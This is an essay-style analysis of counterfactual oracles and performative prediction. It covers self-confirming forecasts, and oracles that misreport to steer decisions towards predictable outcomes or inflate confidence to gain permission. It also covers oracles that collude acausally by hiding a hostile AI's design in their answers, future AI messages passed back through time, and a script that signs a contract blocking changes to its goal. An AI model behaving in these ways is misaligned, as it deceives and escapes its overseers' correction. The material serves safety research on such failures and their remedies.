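At first only firm A has an oracle, and it learns from its erased answers that the company makes 6. Then firm B launches an oracle. When an erasure hides B's answer, people still read A's 6, so B's oracle learns to answer 7.8. A's oracle is still learning too, and when its answers are erased, people now read B's 7.8, which makes the profit 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. After A's oracle has adjusted to that, B's moves to 9.53. Each step closes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to the self-confirming 10.5.

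Neither oracle is rewarded for higher profit, and each correctly reports what would happen if nobody read its own answer. Their answers still settle very close to the one an oracle with no safeguards would give. The safeguard changes the result only because both answers are occasionally erased at once. If each firm independently erases 1 per cent of its answers, the two oracles settle at 10.39 instead of 10.5.

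The result is milder if each oracle predicts a world where it doesn't exist, rather than one where its answer is hidden. With two oracles, each predicts a world with only one, which would answer 6, so both answer 7.8. With three, each predicts a world with two and answers 8.88, and with four, each answers 9.53. Rubi and Johannes generalize this to n oracles, which end up n iterations into the process unless they reach a fixed point sooner.

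### When the answers converge

The forecasts in this example settle because investors respond to a forecast by less than its full amount. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, give a general test of convergence for predictors that keep retraining on data they have all influenced. They build a matrix whose entries measure how far one predictor's published answer can move another's best answer. If the matrix's spectral radius, its long-run amplification factor, is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point wherever it starts.

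For our two firms the matrix is

C = [0, 0.6; 0.6, 0]

The zeros appear because each oracle learns only from answers nobody read, so it has no direct influence on its own grades. The spectral radius is 0.6, the same as for a single oracle trained on its own published forecasts, which would have the one-entry matrix [0.6]. Hiding the answers removed each oracle's direct influence on itself, but each still influences itself through the other.

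Now suppose there are three firms and investors add up the effects of the forecasts they read instead of averaging them. Each oracle then learns from a world with two published forecasts, and the spectral radius is 1.2. If all three forecasts start at 6, they rise to 4.2 + 1.2 × 6 = 11.4, then to 17.88, and keep rising until investors stop believing them. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no general guarantee of stability can extend past the threshold, though they don't claim that every system above it fails. They admit that the influences are hard to measure, because measuring one requires knowing what would have happened after a different forecast.

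Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, found a worse failure in a model where forecasts push the outcome away from themselves, as a forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers elsewhere. Predictors that adjust slowly enough converge to the best forecast. But at any fixed speed of adjustment, the forecasts can become chaotic if the predictors' combined influence on the outcome is large enough. Tiny differences in the starting point then grow until nobody can predict where the system will go.

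Convergence isn't always good either. Suppose that 2 per cent of a city's petrol stations run dry on an ordinary weekend. If drivers read a forecast above 20 per cent, they fill their tanks early and 60 per cent run dry. Forecasts of 2 and 60 per cent are therefore both self-confirming. Two firms' oracles both forecast 2 per cent until a data error one Friday leads firm A's to answer 40. Firm B's oracle predicts how drivers will react to that forecast and answers 60. The next week, A's oracle does the same with B's forecast and also answers 60. From then on, whenever an erasure hides one forecast, drivers read the other, 60 per cent of stations run dry, and the machine grades the hidden forecast as correct. With only one oracle, an erasure would have left drivers with no forecast to react to, and the grade would have exposed the mistake.

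Rubi and Johannes expect fixed points to look good to the people who hear them, since people usually won't act out a forecast that ends badly for them. They recognise an exception where it makes sense for each person to join in, such as selling shares when everyone expects a fall. The petrol queue is another example. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that models that learn from people they have already influenced can reach a stable point, though some of these points are worse than others.

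Paul Christiano asked in the *Contest* discussion why convergence to a fixed point should be considered bad. He wants to get useful work out of machine learning without creating a powerful optimiser that works against people, and a fixed point needn't involve one. I think he's right about the company and the petrol stations, where no system is trying to achieve anything. The motive guarantee holds in both cases. But the city has still lost its petrol, and the erasures haven't prevented self-confirming forecasts, which is what people relied on them to do.

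### One oracle, asked every morning

This can happen with a single firm. Suppose a bank asks one counterfactual oracle every working day about the same company's quarterly profit and publishes each answer, and investors act on the latest forecast. On Monday the oracle answers 6. On Tuesday it predicts the profit if nobody reads Tuesday's answer. Investors would still have Monday's 6, so it answers 7.8. Its answer reaches 9.92 by Friday and 10.45 by the end of the second week.

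The halting rule doesn't prevent this, because these forecasts rise when people have read the earlier ones. Myopia doesn't help either, since the oracle isn't planning anything on Monday. If a wrapper keeps asking about the same quantity, its earlier forecasts influence its later ones, just as the two firms' forecasts influenced each other.

Related questions can have the same effect. Rubi and Johannes expect operators who want an answer to ask repeatedly in different words, and note that answers to separate questions may be logically connected. If an erasure hides an oracle's profit forecast but people read its dividend forecast, they can estimate the hidden number.

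Even an oracle that assumes it doesn't exist can run into this problem alone. Being asked an important question is evidence that people want an oracle's opinion. Without this oracle, they would probably build and ask another one, which would reason the same way about its own absence. The answers then pass back up the chain until they reach a fixed point, which the real oracle reports.

### Three repairs

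The most direct fix is for all the firms to share one random device, so that an erasure hides every forecast at once. The oracles then learn what happens when nobody reads any of them, and all of them answer 6 for the company. Separate devices can't achieve this because their erasures would rarely coincide. At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, two firms would hide their answers together once in 10,000 questions, and five firms once in ten billion.

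A shared device requires competitors to go without forecasts at the same time, until the question resolves. A firm that secretly kept its oracle running would have the only forecast on the market, so firms would be most tempted to cheat exactly when the agreement mattered. The firms would also have to agree on what counts as an oracle. Rubi and Johannes see no clear boundary, because many existing systems make predictions that affect markets, and people create asset bubbles even without technical help.

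Another fix is to have each oracle predict a world where nobody can build oracles. This rules out every kind of interaction between oracles, but the answers describe a world very unlike ours. Rubi and Johannes think such a world might still produce useful research on AI alignment, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI, because it would have no advanced AI to delay. They also know of no way to train the oracle, because no random event can cause a question to be resolved in a world without oracles.

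*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly recommends asking language models for the work that humans would do without AI, because any AI system whose output the model predicts may be unsafe. It also identifies a risk in asking for research far ahead of anything humans could plausibly write today, because the most likely explanation for such a text might be that a hidden malign AI produced it.

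The remaining proposal is to imagine replacing the oracle with a simple substitute that always gives the same forecast. The real oracle predicts what would happen if people read the substitute's forecast. If that forecast is always 5, the company's profit would be 4.2 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2, and the oracle reports 7.2. The calculation stops there, so the answer can't drift towards 10.5.

This version seems easier to train than a world without oracles, since the operators could publish the substitute's forecast whenever an erasure hides the real one. With several firms, the operators would again need the shared device. The oracle's forecast also depends on the substitute's, which someone has to choose. Raising the substitute's forecast by 1 raises the oracle's by 0.6, so whoever picks the substitute has some control over every later answer. Rubi and Johannes warn against letting the oracle influence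 that choice.

### Questions inside questions

In all these cases people read other answers by accident or because a competitor published them. In *Contest*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed letting people deliberately consult the oracle while they prepare its grade. He wanted to use a counterfactual oracle for iterated amplification, a plan to build a strong question-answerer by having a person answer hard questions with help from the current version of the system.

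Suppose an eye clinic asks how to shorten its waiting list, and an erasure hides the oracle's answer. A consultant then writes an answer by hand, but may ask the oracle other questions along the way, such as how many patients miss their appointments. Erasures can hide these answers too, and people handle them in the same way. Finally, a program compares the consultant's answer with the hidden one. For a question Q and an oracle M, the loss is

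L = d(H(Q | M), M(Q))

where H(Q | M) is the human's answer with the oracle's help, M(Q) is the hidden answer, and d is a measure of how different they are.

Wei Dai worried that the oracle might answer the sub-questions in ways that make the main answer easier to predict. For instance, it could exaggerate the number of missed appointments so that the consultant would make the standard recommendation to send reminders. Christiano replied that the oracle is rewarded for a sub-question only when an erasure hides its answer from the consultant. An oracle that optimizes only its reward on the current question therefore gains nothing by steering the consultant. One that also optimizes its reward on other questions is a problem even without nesting, because it could use each answer to get easier questions later.

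Wei Dai thought nesting still made matters worse. He argued that manipulation in a plain series of questions can change which questions the oracle gets, but in a nested series it can also improve the score on a question the oracle already has. Christiano wasn't convinced that the difference was so clear. He also objected to the style of argument on both sides, because showing that a behaviour earns no reward doesn't show that training will produce a system without it. He preferred to ask which system training would select, which by default would be the one that had best predicted the erased cases so far. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* lists a $50 award to him for the critique.

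Another participant found an example that works even if the oracle has no wider concerns. Suppose the oracle answers every question with the same text, a very persuasive argument for giving that text as one's answer. The consultant asks about missed appointments, reads the argument, is persuaded and writes it down. The hidden answer to the main question is then the same text, so the loss is 0. Given how the oracle answers the sub-questions, no other answer to the main question would score better. As in the petrol shortage example, the oracle's answer makes itself correct, though here it is an argument rather than a number.

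Limiting the depth of questioning should help here. At the lowest level, people would have to answer without the oracle, so the persuasive text would score badly, and better answers there would improve the grades one level up.

Hubinger considered several changes of his own, including rewarding the oracle only if erasures had also hidden the answers to all the sub-questions. With ten sub-questions and an erasure rate of 1 per cent, that happens once in 10²² attempts. Hubinger suggested making erasures more likely, or rewards larger, at deeper levels. But Wei Dai pointed out that in a complete erasure people would have to do all the work by hand. If each question leads to ten more, three levels of sub-questions come to 1,111 questions, and six levels to more than a million. People would run out of time, so the oracle would have no useful answer to predict. Wei Dai thought it would make more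 sense to predict what some people would write after thinking by themselves for a while. Hubinger agreed this was a good point.

Hubinger then proposed subtracting from each question's loss the average loss on the other questions in the tree. The adjusted losses then always sum to zero, so copies of the oracle can't all gain by making people easier to predict. But he noted that the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the answer to the question at hand, so gradient descent would adjust the system exactly as before. The change matters only if training has produced a system that pursues the stated loss.

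Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proved that a related scheme works for advice on decisions. Two or more predictors forecast what each available action would lead to, and each receives its own accuracy score minus the average of the others'. A more predictable outcome raises everyone's accuracy score equally, so no predictor gains by pushing the decision-maker towards it. In a toy environment, training this way also removed manipulative behaviour the models had already learned. But someone has to score all the predictors together, which one company can do with its own systems but rival companies probably can't.

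### Messages passed back through time

The oracles so far have predicted prices, shortages and people's opinions, but some of the most attractive uses involve predicting text. cousin_it, another *Contest* entrant, suggested that people promise that, a week after any erasure, they will write a message telling their past selves what they most wish they had known. The oracle predicts this message, which might contain scientific papers, the locations of disasters or winning lottery numbers.

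People could extend the range by passing messages along. The message written in week 10 would include the oracle's prediction of the week 11 message, and so on. cousin_it called this a "bucket brigade" and warned against it.

Suppose a hostile AI would take over in week 52 if the oracles had no effect. The oracle in week 51 predicts what people will write a week later, but by then the AI controls what gets written, and it writes instructions that will lead readers to build it. If no erasure occurs in week 51, people read the prediction and may follow the instructions, which would bring the AI about a week early. The oracle in week 50 would then be predicting a week in which the AI is in control, so the instructions can move back another week. Eventually they could reach people in week 1, even though every oracle along the way is myopic and predicts accurately.

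Wei Dai noted that this requires an unusual sort of AI. It writes the message in a world where an erasure has hidden the oracle's answer, but the benefit goes to a version of itself in a different world, where people read the prediction. An AI that cares only about its own world would not write the message. Philosophers call this choice counterfactual mugging, after a thought experiment in which someone who has lost a coin toss must decide whether to pay, knowing that if they had won, they would have received a prize only if they were the kind of person who pays after losing.

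cousin_it at first concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers. Wei Dai found this too categorical, since it depends on how likely the various conditions are. After further discussion, cousin_it accepted a simpler remedy, which is to stop using oracles for N days whenever an oracle with a range of N days has an erasure. The hidden world then contains no later predictions to pass on, and the chain breaks after one step. The AI of week 52 could still reach people in week 51, but not in week 50. cousin_it suggested that operators could buy "erasure insurance" to compensate their customers for the interruption.

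This is the halting rule, but it has to cover everybody's oracles. If one firm keeps publishing predicted messages during another's pause, the hidden world again contains text from further in the future. A less demanding precaution is to agree on a date that no prediction may span, so that messages from after that date can't reach anyone before it.

Shorter prediction ranges also help, as they do against anyone who might seize the grader, and so does choosing better text to predict. Wei Dai had proposed predicting the most popular posts on a public alignment forum. When someone asked what would happen if an AI had written some of them, he suggested using a private forum inside a research team. These measures don't stop a hostile AI that arises within the range of a single prediction. But a chain of this kind requires such an AI in its future, and can only make it arrive earlier.

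### Cooperation without communication

Oracles might be able to create a hostile AI that nobody would otherwise have built. Armstrong's post *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* argues that two counterfactual oracles could do this. Each would hide the design of an AI in its answer, perhaps in the last few digits of a long number, where it would barely reduce accuracy. That AI would then give the other oracle the maximum reward.

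Suppose each firm independently erases 1 per cent of its oracle's answers, and an honest answer scores 0.9 on average when graded. An honest oracle's expected reward is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. If both oracles plant designs, then nearly every time A's answer is erased, people read B's, build the AI, and A gets 1. A's expected reward rises to almost 0.01. B gets nothing in that case, but A's planted design does the same for B when B's answer is erased. Neither oracle loses reward by helping the other, because each is rewarded only when its own answer is erased.

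The oracles never communicate. Each plants its design because it concludes that the other, reasoning the same way, will too. Decision theorists call this superrationality or acausal trade. An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes would not plant a design, since doing so brings it no reward if the other's answer is already fixed. According to Rubi and Johannes, superrational reasoning can undo the benefits of myopia, and which kind of reasoning a system uses can't be determined from ordinary training examples. They hope that training produces causal reasoning by default.

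Causal reasoning wouldn't protect an oracle completely. If B's oracle will plant its design whatever happens, and A's oracle can predict this, then A's oracle has to forecast a world that includes the hostile AI. Its best answer is whatever that AI will make true, which may include a design of the AI's own.

A comment on Armstrong's post gives an example that involves no bargaining. One oracle predicts share prices, another predicts crop yields, and each simulates a world without itself. Suppose both forecasts happen to encode the same hostile AI. Once built, the AI manipulates markets and farms so that the real figures encode it again, which makes both forecasts correct. This is a fixed point, like the petrol shortage, but the oracles wouldn't necessarily reach it. Two oracles that start from honest forecasts and adjust step by step, like those of firms A and B, would have no obvious route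 to it. A system that searched widely for self-consistent answers might find one like it.

The commenter proposes that each oracle assume that every process in the world with the same logical structure as itself outputs nothing. In the company example, both firms' oracles would then answer 6. The commenter compares this to simulating a world in which the millionth digit of pi is always 7, even in the maths books. The commenter concedes that it might be hard to define formally what counts as the same computation.

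A shared random device comes close to doing this physically. If the same event always hides both answers, nobody reads B's planted design when A can earn a reward, so the trade is worthless. But the device can't hide answers people have already read. If they read a planted design last week, the resulting AI may be running when this week's shared erasure occurs, and it can then reward whichever oracles are awaiting their grades.

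## Taking the action with the best predicted result

Most self-confirming predictions come true because people change what they do after hearing them. A wrapper can avoid this by querying the oracle about each available action separately. Suppose a salvage company has a script that chooses how to refloat grounded ships. For each method, the script queries an oracle for the probability that the ship will be afloat within a week if the crew uses that method. It then sends the crew an order to use the method with the highest probability.

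Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use a Covid-19 example to show how conditional forecasts help. Suppose a government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be right, because a high one leads to few infections and a low one to many. The government can instead ask for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. The answers, "few" and "many" respectively, are both correct whatever it decides.

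For this approach to work, the forecast must affect the result only through the choice of action, so the list of actions has to be detailed enough. In an example from Hudson, a professor asks an AI about nearby restaurants but doesn't specify what to order at each. A forecast of a disappointing lunch might lead the professor to order something cheap, which would make the forecast come true.

### When a false forecast scores better

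The salvage company only sees the result of the method it uses. Suppose that unloading the cargo and waiting for a high tide (method A) works with probability 0.6, and pulling with a single tug (method B) works with probability 0.1. The outcome is 1 if the ship floats and 0 if it doesn't, and the oracle's score is

1 − (outcome − forecast)²

This is a proper scoring rule, so the oracle would maximize its expected score by reporting honestly if its forecasts had no effect on the company's decision. An honest oracle reports 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, the script picks A, and the expected score is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. If the oracle instead reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the script picks B, and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.91. The oracle gets a higher expected score by steering the company to a method that fails 90% of the time, because the failure is easy to predict.

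An honest forecast for an action that succeeds with probability p has an expected score of 1 − p(1 − p). This is lowest for an even chance and highest when success or failure is certain. The oracle has a reason to lie when the best available action has a substantial chance of failing. If the list also contained a method that works 95 per cent of the time, the oracle would have no reason to lie, since an honest forecast for that method scores about 0.95.

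The company couldn't discover the lie from its records. About one ship in ten would float after the tug pulled it, as forecast, and the false figure of 0.05 would never be tested. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct but not counterfactually correct.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave an example of this kind in 2010. According to Hudson, they also proved that when a single forecaster's client always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both that the client takes the best action and that the forecast for it is honest.

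Boeken and colleagues extend the impossibility result to other ways of choosing an action, and find cases in which even the forecast for the chosen action is false. Suppose that when the forecasts are close to the truth, a wrapper tends to pick an action that is hard to predict. The oracle may then gain by distorting all of its forecasts, because this leads the wrapper to pick an action that is easier to predict.

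A similar conflict arises when a system's stated confidence determines whether it may act without asking a person. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study an AI agent that earns reward both for stating its confidence accurately and for carrying out tasks it has permission to do. Suppose it needs a confidence of 0.9 to get permission, and its true chance of success is 0.7. Claiming 0.9 lowers its accuracy reward by only 0.2² = 0.04, so it gains by exaggerating whenever the expected reward for acting is greater than that. They tested five predictions of their theory on language models by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. All five predictions held across 540 configurations and in two further model families.

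### Testing actions at random

An oracle has no reason to be accurate about an action nobody will ever take. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) prove that forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if the decision-maker takes each one with nonzero probability. There are exceptions with a single forecaster, but they are too rare to be much use.

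Occasional tests alone aren't enough. Suppose the salvage script uses the method with the higher forecast 95 per cent of the time and the other one 5 per cent of the time. A forecast of 0.05 for A has an expected score of 0.76 − 0.55² ≈ 0.46 when the crew tests A. The false report has an average score of 0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.46 ≈ 0.89, compared with 0.77 for the honest one.

Chen and colleagues therefore divide each score by the probability of the action taken, so a test that happens 5 per cent of the time counts twenty times as much. The expected score is then the same as if the crew had tried both methods. The honest report earns 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67 and the false one about 1.37. Chen and colleagues compare the situation to that of a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that are unlikely to be graded unless those questions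 count for proportionally more.

Erasure makes the division unnecessary. When an erasure hides the forecasts, the script draws a method by lot, the crew uses it, and a machine grades the oracle's forecast for that method. Write q(a) for the chance of drawing action a, Fₐ for its result, oₐ for the forecast and ε for the erasure rate. The expected reward is

𝔼(R) = ε · Σₐ q(a) · 𝔼(S(Fₐ, oₐ))

The forecasts can't change which action the script draws or how that action turns out, so the oracle does best by reporting its actual forecast for every action that has some chance of being drawn. When there is no erasure, the script can always take the action with the highest forecast.

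But the crew must use the method it draws. If the list contains 50 methods and one would break the ship in two, then at an erasure rate of 1 per cent the lottery selects that method once in 5,000 jobs on average. A company with 300 jobs a year would break a ship about once every 17 years. A script that made one decision a minute with the same odds would take its worst action about 105 times a year.

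Chen and colleagues describe a promise to risk actions one knows to be bad as "possibly noncredible". If the oracle expects the crew to refuse to use the dangerous method, it again has no reason to be honest about it. The company could remove that method from the lottery, but it should then remove it from the list too, since the script might otherwise choose a method based on a forecast that nobody would ever check. People would have to recognise dangerous methods without the oracle's help, and they may want to ask the oracle precisely whether an unfamiliar method is dangerous.

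A lottery also works badly for long plans. If a plan has 20 steps with 50 options for each, there are about 10³⁴ possible plans, nearly all nonsense. A perfect reward maximiser would still be honest about the sensible ones, but a system that learns from its grades would learn almost entirely from nonsense plans, and people would have to hope that its accuracy carried over to sensible ones.

Two other proposals avoid random actions. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests grading forecasts against private evidence that doesn't depend on the decision. The salvage company could test a randomly drawn method on a scale model in a tank, keep the result secret, and have the oracle forecast the tank results. The decision about the real ship then has no effect on the oracle's score. But if the scale model doesn't reproduce the way mud grips a hull,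 the forecasts won't account for it either.

Boeken and colleagues propose subtracting an estimate of the error that no forecaster could have avoided, which requires at least two results for each action taken. An honest forecast then has an expected penalty of zero for both A and B, so the oracle gains nothing from a predictable failure. But there is also no penalty for a false forecast about a method the company doesn't use, so the company would have to rely on the oracle to be honest without an incentive.

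### Giving the oracle a share in success

When every outcome is simply good or bad, a scoring rule that favours success solves the problem without any random tests. Suppose the oracle's score is

2 × outcome × forecast − forecast²

An honest forecast now has an expected score of p², which is 0.36 for method A and 0.01 for method B. If the oracle understates A's chances so that the script picks B, its expected score is at most 0.01, so it scores better by forecasting A honestly. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the same remedy for an oracle that picks part of its own question.

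Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies the general case, in which an expert recommends an action and predicts its result. It proves that the client can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the result, its expected value to the client. Rewarding accuracy about anything else, such as the spread of possible results, would tempt the expert to recommend an action whose result is easy to predict.

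They also show that every scoring rule that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. A share pays out in proportion to how well the project goes, so an expert who owns some wants to recommend the best action. If the client offers shares at a range of prices, the expert buys until the price reaches a share's expected value, which reveals that value to the client. With several experts, the client must not let anyone bet against the project, because anyone who did would profit from its failure.

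This remedy gives up the guarantee about the oracle's motives, because an oracle with shares in the salvage job gains if the ship floats. That does little harm while the oracle can only rate 50 methods that people have already checked. If it also writes the crew's instructions, it gains from any wording that gets the ship off the rocks, including wording that hides a danger to the crew.

Hudson adds that the client has to assign a number to every outcome, and that some actions may change what the client values or whether the client can report it honestly. Wei Dai's "Consequentialist" had the same weakness, since an oracle could recommend a course of action that put friendlier judges in charge. Rubi and Johannes similarly point out that asking an oracle to choose whichever of several self-confirming predictions is best for humanity raises the question of what to aim for. Building an AI that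 acts directly raises the same question, and people turned to oracles to avoid it.

### Competition between two oracles

Hudson's joint scoring, which subtracts the others' average score from each oracle's own, needs no such shares. Suppose the salvage company asks two oracles about both methods. For each method, the script uses the more favourable of the two forecasts, then picks the method that looks best. Both oracles report 0.1 for B, and only their forecasts for A vary:

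| First oracle's forecast for A | Second oracle's forecast for A | Method chosen | First oracle's expected score | Second oracle's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | A | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | B | 0 | 0 |

If both oracles understate A's chances, the company uses the tug and both score 0. Either one could then gain 0.30 by switching to the honest forecast, which would make the script choose A and expose the other's error. Exaggeration also fails, because an oracle that reported 0.9 for B would get B chosen but lose 0.64 to a rival that reported 0.1.

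Hudson proves that with this scoring and this way of choosing, the company always gets its preferred action once neither oracle can gain by changing its report. A rule that treats all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike can achieve this only if the scores cancel out in this way, so developers are unlikely to create such incentives by accident. If the company also wants strict incentives for honesty about methods it won't normally use, it can randomise among those it finds acceptable and never test one that would break the ship.

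Hudson tested the scheme on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight actions. Networks without joint scoring became the most accurate about whichever action the simulated user took, because they pushed the user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit levelled off. With joint scoring, both kept improving. The test was deliberately harsh, because the training method directly rewarded the networks for influencing the choice, which ordinary training on past data doesn't do.

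The proof assumes that all the oracles know the true probabilities. Hudson found no dishonesty when the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of one network, but the theory doesn't yet cover oracles with different information.

The table also shows a problem when the two oracles are copies of the same system. They score 0 if both are honest and 0 if both understate A. If each expects the other to make the same choice, as in the superrational reasoning that Armstrong worried about, neither expects a higher score from being honest. An oracle expects to gain from honesty only if it treats the other's forecast as fixed.

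### The highest forecast is usually too high

Suppose the company has solved the scoring problem, and the oracle's forecasts are as likely to be too low as too high. The chosen method will still tend to do worse than forecast, because picking the highest forecast favours methods the oracle has overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

In a 2007 correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler give figures for choosing the option with the highest forecast out of three. If the options are equally good, that forecast is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the forecasting error. The overestimate shrinks when the options really differ. When each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the average overestimate is 0.54, and the chosen option is the best one 73 per cent of the time. At a gap of two standard deviations,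 the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent.

The more options the oracle compares, the more it tends to overrate the one with the best prediction. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, that option is overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average when there are 1,000 options, and by about 4.9 when there are a million. Errors with a common cause affect the choice less. If the oracle has misjudged the tide, for example, all the methods may look too promising, but none gains an advantage over the others. If three quarters of the variance in the errors is shared in this way, the average overestimate for 1,000 options falls by half, to 1.6 standard deviations.

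Choosing the action with the best predicted result goes wrong when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose the company wants to make as much money as possible and has 1,000 equally profitable plans. The forecasts for 990 familiar plans have errors with a standard deviation of €5,000, and those for ten strange plans have errors with a standard deviation of €30,000. The largest upward error is about €16,000 among the familiar plans and €46,000 among the strange ones, so a strange plan has the highest forecast about 97 per cent of the time. People also know least about the other effects a strange plan might have.

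An ideal oracle wouldn't have this problem. Its honest answer is the expected value given everything it knows, so with little evidence about a strange plan it would stay close to the average for such plans. A trained system only approximates this. The usual correction moves each forecast towards the average, and moves less reliable forecasts further. If the plans' true values vary as much as the forecasting errors do, the correction halves each forecast's distance from the average. Before correction, the best-looking of 1,000 plans appears to be 4.6 standard deviations better than average, but it is really about 2.3 better.

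Grades from random erasures won't show how large the effect is, because they measure the error for a typical method rather than for the one with the best predicted result. The company can measure the effect in its ordinary jobs by comparing each chosen method's forecast with what happened. It should use these comparisons only to adjust its own expectations, because if it rewarded the oracle based on them, the oracle would again gain by steering the script towards predictable methods.

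### An honest forecast of a harmful plan

Suppose one method on the list is to pump the ship's fuel into the sea, which lightens the ship so that it floats off 95 per cent of the time. The oracle honestly forecasts 0.95, the script chooses this method, and the fuel reaches the beaches. As with the water company's pumping schedules, the motive guarantee holds but the outcome guarantee fails, because the script selects methods only by their predicted chance of refloating the ship.

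More accuracy can make this worse. An oracle with large errors might have rated pumping out the fuel below unloading the cargo, whereas an accurate one would reliably put pumping out the fuel first. A longer list also gives the script more chances to find something harmful. If one method in 500 does serious damage of a kind the script doesn't measure, a list of 10 has a 2 per cent chance of including one, and a list of 1,000 has an 86 per cent chance. Harmful methods may well score highly, because leaving out a precaution often makes a job quicker and cheaper.

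The script could instead choose at random from the top tenth of the list. If two methods on a list of 1,000 are harmful, it would then pick one of them at most 2 per cent of the time, even if both rank near the top. The chosen method's average error would also fall from 3.2 standard deviations to about 1.8. But the company would usually miss the best method, and over hundreds of jobs a 2 per cent risk would still lead to several spills.

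### A goal that people can read and change

A defender of this kind of wrapper can reply that its goal is at least visible. The salvage script's goal is a line of code, so anyone who reads it can see that it doesn't mention oil, and a programmer can change it in an afternoon. In a trained agent, whatever plays the role of a goal is spread over billions of numbers, and developers have to infer it from behaviour.

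The company can also ask the oracle how many litres of fuel each method would leave in the water. An oracle that satisfies the motive guarantee has no reason to hide the spill, whereas an agent whose only goal was to get the ship afloat might. This seems a strong argument for keeping the forecasts separate from the goal.

But people can read the goal and still not know which actions will satisfy it. Somebody has to think of spilled fuel before the company can ask about it. Once the script rules out fuel spills, the method with the highest forecast may be one that throws the cargo overboard, and once that is ruled out, one that blasts a channel through a reef. A counterfactual oracle also needs a machine to measure each kind of damage after an erasure, which is easy enough for litres of fuel but hard for the health of a reef.

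Changing the goal after an accident helps if people notice the damage and can repair it, and if whoever controls the script cares about it. If the fines for a spill are lower than the wages for a week's delay, the company's managers may leave the line of code as it is, even if they fully understand it.

The reply is weakest when the script's actions can affect the people who would change it. Suppose the company also lets the script make business decisions, and has it maximise the number of ships refloated over the next ten years. One option is a contract with an insurer that forbids any change to the company's procedures. Without the contract, the managers would probably add safety rules that slow the work down. The oracle honestly forecasts more refloated ships with the contract than without it, so the script signs it.

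The oracle does not aim to protect the goal, and the script is still a few lines long. The managers can read the goal as easily as before, but they can no longer change it without breaking the contract. Signing the contract would not have improved the score of a script judged on one ship in one week, because it wouldn't have helped to float that ship.

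## Predicting what human overseers would order, and doing it

The salvage script did harm because of what its line of code left out. A wrapper doesn't need such a line if it asks the oracle what people would order in the present situation. Wei Dai proposed this in *Contest* under the name "Superintelligent Agents". A counterfactual oracle predicts which action a committee of humans would recommend next, and a program performs that action. If the committee would object to fuel on the beaches, an accurate prediction reflects that objection, even if nobody thought of fuel beforehand.

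### One cycle

Suppose a group of hospitals keeps its medicines in a central depot, and three pharmacists decide what the depot should buy, send out or destroy. Once a minute, a script sends the oracle a file with stock levels, new prescriptions, suppliers' messages and all earlier orders. The oracle predicts the order the pharmacists would give, and its prediction goes into a sealed store. A random device then triggers an erasure with probability 1 in 1,000.

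If there is no erasure, the script carries out the predicted order. If there is one, the pharmacists receive the same file, discuss it and give an order, which the script carries out instead. A program scores the hidden prediction by how well it matches their order, and the run continues.

Predicting orders suits a fast wrapper better than forecasting results does. The hotel's script had to wait 30 days after each erasure, whereas the depot's script waits only until the pharmacists have decided. If that takes two hours, the script works 89 per cent of the time, and the oracle gets about 470 graded answers a year instead of the hotel's 12. The prediction is also easier to use because the pharmacists' order depends only on what happened before they gave it, so the script's later actions can't make the prediction wrong.

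An oracle scored only for exact matches does best by always predicting the most likely order. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the pharmacists would refuse to buy from a certain supplier, the oracle predicts that they would buy, so the script never refuses. Real pharmacists who faced ten independent decisions with the same odds would refuse at least once 97 per cent of the time. For the script to refuse as often as they would, the oracle has to report a probability for each possible order, and the script has to draw an order with those probabilities.

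Orders written in prose are harder to compare. For a related entry, Wei Dai suggested using a trained model to measure the similarity between two texts, but warned that the oracle might produce text that attacks the model. People might then have to use a simpler measure.

### Orders that are questions

The committee can also recommend asking the oracle more questions. Suppose the oracle predicts that the pharmacists would first want to know what would happen if the depot bought its insulin from a cheaper factory. The script submits that question and adds the answer to the file. If an erasure occurs, the depot switches to the cheaper factory and the pharmacists record what happens. After several questions about different actions, the script asks what the pharmacists would recommend if they knew all the predicted consequences. If an erasure occurs then, the real pharmacists read the earlier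 answers and decide.

Wei Dai noted that a committee could implement various agents this way. The sequence above amounts to a kind of quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the better actions a person might take instead of searching for the best one. The committee could also run Hubinger's scheme of nested questions.

These extra questions bring back some of the earlier difficulties. If an erasure hides the answer to a question about a whole winter's insulin supply, the depot could halt for months. The pharmacists also read the oracle's answers before they decide, so a persuasive answer could sway them. Wei Dai later added that the committee might do better to give the consequences a numerical score. A two-digit score leaves much less room for persuasion than a page of prose.

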